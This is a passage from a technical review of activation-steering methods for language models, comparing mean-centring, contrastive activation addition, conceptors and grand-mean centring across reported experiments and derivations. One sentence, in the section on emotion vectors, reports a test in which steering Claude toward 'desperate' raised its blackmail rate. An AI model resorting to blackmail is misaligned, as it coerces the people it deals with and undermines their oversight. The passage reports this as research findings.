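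The gain was uneven, however. An average rise of 16.5 points is 99 points spread over six tasks, and most of it came from country-capital and English-French. If those two account for more than half, the other four gained less than about 12 points each on average. The choice of layer seems to matter as much as the centring. The uncentred average scored 29.2% here at layer 15, against 9.5% in the earlier experiment at layer 9, which is a bigger difference than centring made. (The two papers' set-ups may differ in other ways, such as which queries they include.)

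The same caution applies to comparing the centred average's 45.7% with the function vector's 57.5%. Taken at face value, one subtraction achieves a good part of what the search through 448 heads does, with far less computation. The function vector may also succeed partly because it contains less of the offset to begin with, since it sums the outputs of ten attention heads, and attention outputs have a weaker offset than the residual stream. Neither paper tests this explanation.

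These tasks also show that a vector's word readout can be a poor guide to how well it steers. Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to their function vectors. The country-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector gave plural nouns, but the English-French vector gave fragments with no clear connection to French. The English-French vector still raised accuracy to 44.7% on prompts without examples, while an artificial vector built to match its 100 top-scoring tokens reached only 4.8%. For country-capital, a vector built the same way reached 58.1%, against 83.2% for the original.

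One reason is that a function vector does more than make certain words more likely, as antonyms show most clearly. If a fixed vector turned "big" into "small" by addition alone, it would also have to turn "small" into "big", and only a vector of zero could do both. Adding the vector must therefore trigger a computation in later layers. In support of this, Todd and colleagues found that the effect is strong when the vector is added in early and middle layers and falls sharply towards the end, where few layers remain to carry out the task.

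### Offset size and the benefit of centring

If the offset makes an uncentred vector less effective, centring should help most at the layers where the offset is largest. Jorgensen and colleagues checked this in the simple-task experiment and found that centring did not help at every layer, and that differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it helped.

This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but perhaps less than it seems to. The model of activations as a shared offset plus scatter gives a rough idea of what to expect. Let $r$ be the length of the offset divided by the length of the scatter. Adding an uncentred average at a strength of 1 doubles the offset in the activation. After the next layer's rescaling, everything else in the activation is smaller than a centred vector would leave it, by a factor of about

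$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2 + 1}{4r^2 + 1}}$$

This rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, assumes that the offset and the scatter are at right angles and ignores the length of the task component.

| Offset relative to scatter | Average cosine | Size of everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 52% |

The damage levels off quickly. As the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the remaining size falls only from 63% to 52%, and it never goes below half. In a model like GPT-J, which has a substantial offset, differences in anisotropy between layers might therefore matter very little, and other factors, such as how clearly a layer represents the task, could easily hide their effect.

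The calculation doesn't explain why centring failed to help at some layers. In late layers, the vector may have little effect with or without centring, because too few layers remain to process it. Elsewhere, the baseline may be the problem, because ordinary text is a poor match for the last token of a list of examples, and the effect of that mismatch could vary by layer. Steering strength may also matter, since centred and uncentred vectors could work best at different values of λ. Postmus and Abreu tuned the strength when they repeated the experiment in 2024.

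## Later experiments: replication and comparison with contrastive activation addition

In the 2023 simple-task experiment, the uncentred vectors may have done worse only because the steering strength was poorly chosen. Postmus and Abreu checked this in 2024 by repeating the experiment with the layer and strength tuned separately for each method. In 2026, other researchers compared a method closely related to mean-centring with CAA on newer models and many more concepts.

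### Replication on GPT-J

Postmus and Abreu kept the model, the tasks and the general-text baseline. For each task they wrote 100 prompts of ten word pairs, left out the last answer, and averaged the activations at the final colon. They then steered GPT-J on 1,000 prompts of a single word and a colon, and checked whether the model's top token matched the start of the right answer. They repeated this five times with fresh samples, trying eight strengths from 0.5 to 5 at each layer. The table gives the best accuracy over all settings.

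| Task | Average activation | Centred average | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.54% | 31.20% | 52.14% | 52.82% |
| Capitalisation | 93.16% | 95.00% | 96.68% | 96.26% |
| Country-capital | 32.04% | 63.90% | 81.62% | 85.32% |
| English-French | 18.88% | 34.32% | 59.02% | 61.32% |
| Past tense | 69.66% | 83.32% | 91.56% | 91.88% |

Centring raised the average over these five tasks from 46.9% to 61.5%. This 14.7-point gain is close to the 16.5-point gain in 2023, and country-capital and English-French again account for most of it. The comparison used each method's best strength, so a poor choice of strength cannot explain the difference. Tuning probably doesn't fix the uncentred vector because, in the derivation, a larger λ leaves the ratio of the task component to the offset unchanged. Postmus and Abreu found that additive steering peaked at a strength of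 about 2 on every task. Adding an uncentred average at that strength triples the offset in the activation.

Reporting the best of many settings slightly inflates every method's score, but it is unlikely to produce a 32-point gap on country-capital. The larger limitation is that these results come from the same model and nearly the same tasks as before. Postmus and Abreu also steered GPT-NeoX-20B, but their comparison with and without centring covers only GPT-J.

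Their main interest was in conceptors, which are matrices that replace the steering vector. To build one, they stack the example activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute

$$C = R\,(R + \gamma^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{X^\top X}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is a setting called the aperture. They then multiply the model's activation by $C$ and by a strength $\beta$, instead of adding anything to it. If the example activations have an average squared size of $s$ along one of the main directions of $R$, the conceptor keeps a fraction $s/(s + \gamma^{-2})$ of whatever the new activation has there. It passes directions that are prominent in the examples almost unchanged and shrinks the rest, which is why Postmus and Abreu call it a "soft projection".

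Even without centring, conceptors beat centred addition on all five tasks, and centring them added only 1.3 points on average. A likely reason is that a conceptor never adds a second copy of the offset. The offset is prominent in the examples, so the uncentred conceptor mostly preserves the model's own offset. The centred version also preserves it, by subtracting the baseline mean before multiplying and adding it back afterwards. But conceptors take more memory than vectors and need more examples to estimate well. At 4,096 entries per activation, the matrix takes 67 MB, compared with about 16 KB for a vector.

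### Grand-mean centring against CAA

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested steering on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For part of the work they used AxBench, a benchmark of concepts such as fishing, dog training or references to islands. They steered each model towards 50 concepts while it answered ten ordinary instructions per concept. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero, so garbled text can't score well, although it could in the 2023 toxicity test.

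Their baseline mean is the average of all the concept averages:

$$v = \mu_t - \mu_G, \qquad \mu_G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mu_c$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the target mean, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of concepts and $\mu_c$ is the average activation over the texts for concept $c$. This is grand-mean centring. Their complete method then filters the vector with a projection, described below. In the table, a tilde marks a figure calculated from the gains that Xenos and colleagues report. The grand-mean scores, for instance, are the complete method's scores minus the 0.17 to 0.19 points that projection added.

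| AxBench score (0 to 2) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| CAA, as implemented | ~0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Grand-mean centring | ~0.60 | ~0.68 | ~0.66 |
| Grand-mean centring with projection | 0.78 | ~0.86 | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Grand-mean centring beat the CAA baseline on all three models and nearly doubled its score on Llama. However, the "CAA" vector for AxBench subtracts the mean of one set of concept-free texts shared by all the concepts, with no matched pairs, so the comparison does not test the 2023 method against CAA as Panickssery and colleagues defined it. This vector is arguably closer to mean-centring, where the baseline is also text about nothing in particular. Subtracting the mean of many other concepts worked better than subtracting the mean of neutral text, so the result is better evidence about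 which baseline to use than about CAA.

This is consistent with the earlier example of sports stories, where a baseline of mixed stories gave a cleaner vector than general text. Texts written to feature some concept probably share features that concept-free texts lack, and only a baseline of other concepts removes these. Xenos and colleagues also varied the number of other concepts. Adding five to ten to the concept-free set improved results markedly, and the score peaked at 0.814 with 20 before declining at 50. This experiment changed both the projection and the baseline, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

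Grand-mean centring has no advantage when there are only two classes, because it gives the same direction as the ordinary difference in means. This applies to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, because its training examples are either truthful or untruthful. On TruthfulQA with Gemma, the complete method scored 92.2 and CAA scored 84.8. Xenos and colleagues scale every vector to length one, so the projection must account for the 7.4-point difference.

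Twenty-three human raters ranked five methods on AxBench in the same order as the judge model did, with the complete method first and CAA well behind. The five did not include grand-mean centring without projection, so its place in the ranking depends only on the judge model.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, tested a method called "DiffMean" on Llama-3-8B and credited it to Jorgensen and colleagues. But their formula averages the differences between positive and negative examples, as CAA does, so the paper doesn't actually compare the two methods. For emotions, the negative examples were sentences expressing the other five emotions, and DiffMean succeeded in 53% of cases, against 4% without steering and 69% with a written instruction. For power- and wealth-seeking answers, the negative examples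 were the opposite answers to the same questions, and DiffMean succeeded in only 1.5% of cases, against 16% without steering. The tasks differ too much for these results to show which kind of negative example makes a better baseline, and neither kind uses general text.

There appears to be no direct test of general-text centring against CAA with matched pairs. Such a test would take little effort. An experimenter could take the positive halves of existing CAA pairs, subtract the matched negatives in one condition and the mean of general text in the other, and tune the strength separately for each.

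### When the examples share a topic

Xenos and colleagues also measured how much harm an unwanted topic can do when most of the target texts share it. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group.

Grand-mean centring scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed examples, a fall of 46%. The cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, so about 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²) lay along the topic direction. Subtracting a baseline cancels a topic only if the baseline contains that topic to the same degree. CAA's matched pairs should avoid this problem, but Xenos and colleagues had no such pairs in this test.

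When they removed the topic component from the vector by hand, the score recovered to 0.583. That requires knowing the unwanted topic in advance. Their projection is meant to work without this knowledge, using only the concept labels:

1. Subtract the grand mean from every activation.
2. For each concept $c$, compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, which records how far that concept's activations spread from the grand mean in every direction.
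3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter. With $N_t$ for the set of other concepts and $r$ for a weight, this gives
$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|N_t|} \sum_{c \in N_t} S_c$$
4. Find the $k$ directions in which $A_t$ is largest. These are directions along which the target's activations spread widely and those of the other concepts do not.
5. Keep only the part of the steering vector that lies within these $k$ directions.

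Texts for the other concepts also vary by topic, so a topic direction tends to do poorly in step 3 and be removed from the vector. With the same skew, the projected vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

On the full set of concepts, the projection's advantage depends heavily on tuning $k$ and $r$, which Xenos and colleagues chose separately for each concept. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ for every concept, the scores were 0.61 on Llama and 0.70 on Gemma, only slightly better than the estimates of 0.60 and 0.66 for grand-mean centring alone. A user who can't tune for each concept may gain little from the extra steps, unless the examples are badly skewed.

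Prompting, which here means a short instruction to work the concept into the response, beat every steering method on AxBench. But over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, on five concepts, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell less with the complete steering method (from 93% to 80%) than with prompting (from 91% to 71%) or CAA (from 36% to 10%). The complete method also beat prompting on truthfulness, personality traits and emotions, on all three models.

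### Baselines in current use

Researchers in 2026 often subtract a mean, but they usually choose a baseline closer to the target than general web text. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to write better training examples in languages with little data. For each of 11 languages, they averaged the activations over texts in that language and subtracted the mean for the other ten. Much of the text is the same sentences translated into every language, so the subtraction largely cancels the content and leaves the language. This method combines CAA's matched content with a baseline of many classes.

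The same paper uses CAA-style pairs for text quality, where each human-written sentence has an obvious counterpart, the same sentence machine-translated into another language and back. Cegin and colleagues trained small classifiers on the generated text and measured their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. At the earliest layer they tested, language vectors improved F1 over unsteered prompts without examples by an average of 2.3 to 3.1 points, depending on the model, and quality vectors improved it by 2.3 to 4.6 points. The vectors target different properties, so these figures don't show which way of building them is better.

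*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* presents its word-list baseline as a simpler alternative to writing many contrasting prompts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for 500 concepts in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, subtracting the mean over 100 unrelated nouns. The resulting vectors have an average cosine of 0.032 with one another, so very little of a shared offset remains. A well-matched baseline should produce an average near zero, but this doesn't show that the individual vectors are accurate. The cosines also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.281. Random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so many of the concepts are clearly related.

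Subtracting a neutral mean doesn't always change the steering vector. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) test whether a model's decisions about loans or college admissions depend on protected attributes such as gender. They first subtract the mean activation of neutral prompts from all their examples, then take a weighted difference between the two sides of a concept, such as female and male. The subtraction would cancel out in an ordinary difference of two means, but it can change a weighted difference if the weights on the two sides add up to different totals.

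In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied 171 emotion vectors in Claude. According to Jeong, they built the vectors by generating emotional text, recording the activations and subtracting a neutral baseline. Jeong also reports that steering with the "desperate" vector raised Claude's blackmail rate in a test from 22% to 72%, and that steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

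Jeong tried this method on small open models with 20 emotions. In one version, the model wrote ten stories for each emotion, and in another it read three prepared passages. Jeong subtracted the mean for neutral text in both. The vectors for opposite emotions had positive cosines in every model, although one would expect them to point in roughly opposite directions. The lowest values were 0.182 for loving and hostile (Mistral 7B) and 0.322 for happy and sad (SmolLM2 1.7B).

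The vectors still worked for steering. In 37 of 40 scenarios, a separate emotion classifier detected a shift in the intended direction. Steering too strongly ruined the text in some models. In the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, raising the steering strength tenfold increased perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 15 to about 1,870.

Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions from positive to negative, or that anisotropy may hide such an order. A constant offset can't be the whole explanation, because it cancels when the neutral mean is subtracted. But emotional texts share features that neutral texts lack, such as a character with strong feelings, and these features would remain in all 20 vectors, like the "story" component in the worked example.

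Grand-mean centring would remove such a shared component. Its likely effect on Jeong's figures can be estimated, although Jeong did not test it. Suppose that all the emotion vectors have length one and are equally aligned with their common mean. If $\bar c$ is their average cosine, counting each vector's pairing with itself, then subtracting the common mean changes a cosine of $c$ into

$$c' = \frac{c - \bar c}{1 - \bar c}$$

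For SmolLM2, $\bar c$ is about 0.39 with the generated stories, and the cosine similarity between happy and sad would fall from 0.322 to about −0.1 after the shared part is removed. For Mistral, $\bar c$ is about 0.47, and the similarity between loving and hostile would fall from 0.182 to about −0.5, if the 0.182 also comes from the generated stories. On this estimate, loving and hostile are clearly opposed without the shared part, while happy and sad are nearly unrelated.

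The small number of neutral texts may also have raised the cosines. Every emotion vector is computed by subtracting the same neutral mean, so they all share any sampling error in that mean. Even if the activations were only random scatter, two emotion vectors would have an expected cosine of about $n/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of texts per emotion and $m$ is the number of neutral texts. With three passages per emotion and three neutral ones, that is 0.5, not far below the averages of 0.60 to 0.67 that Jeong found with the prepared passages. With 200 neutral passages instead of three, it would be about 0.015.
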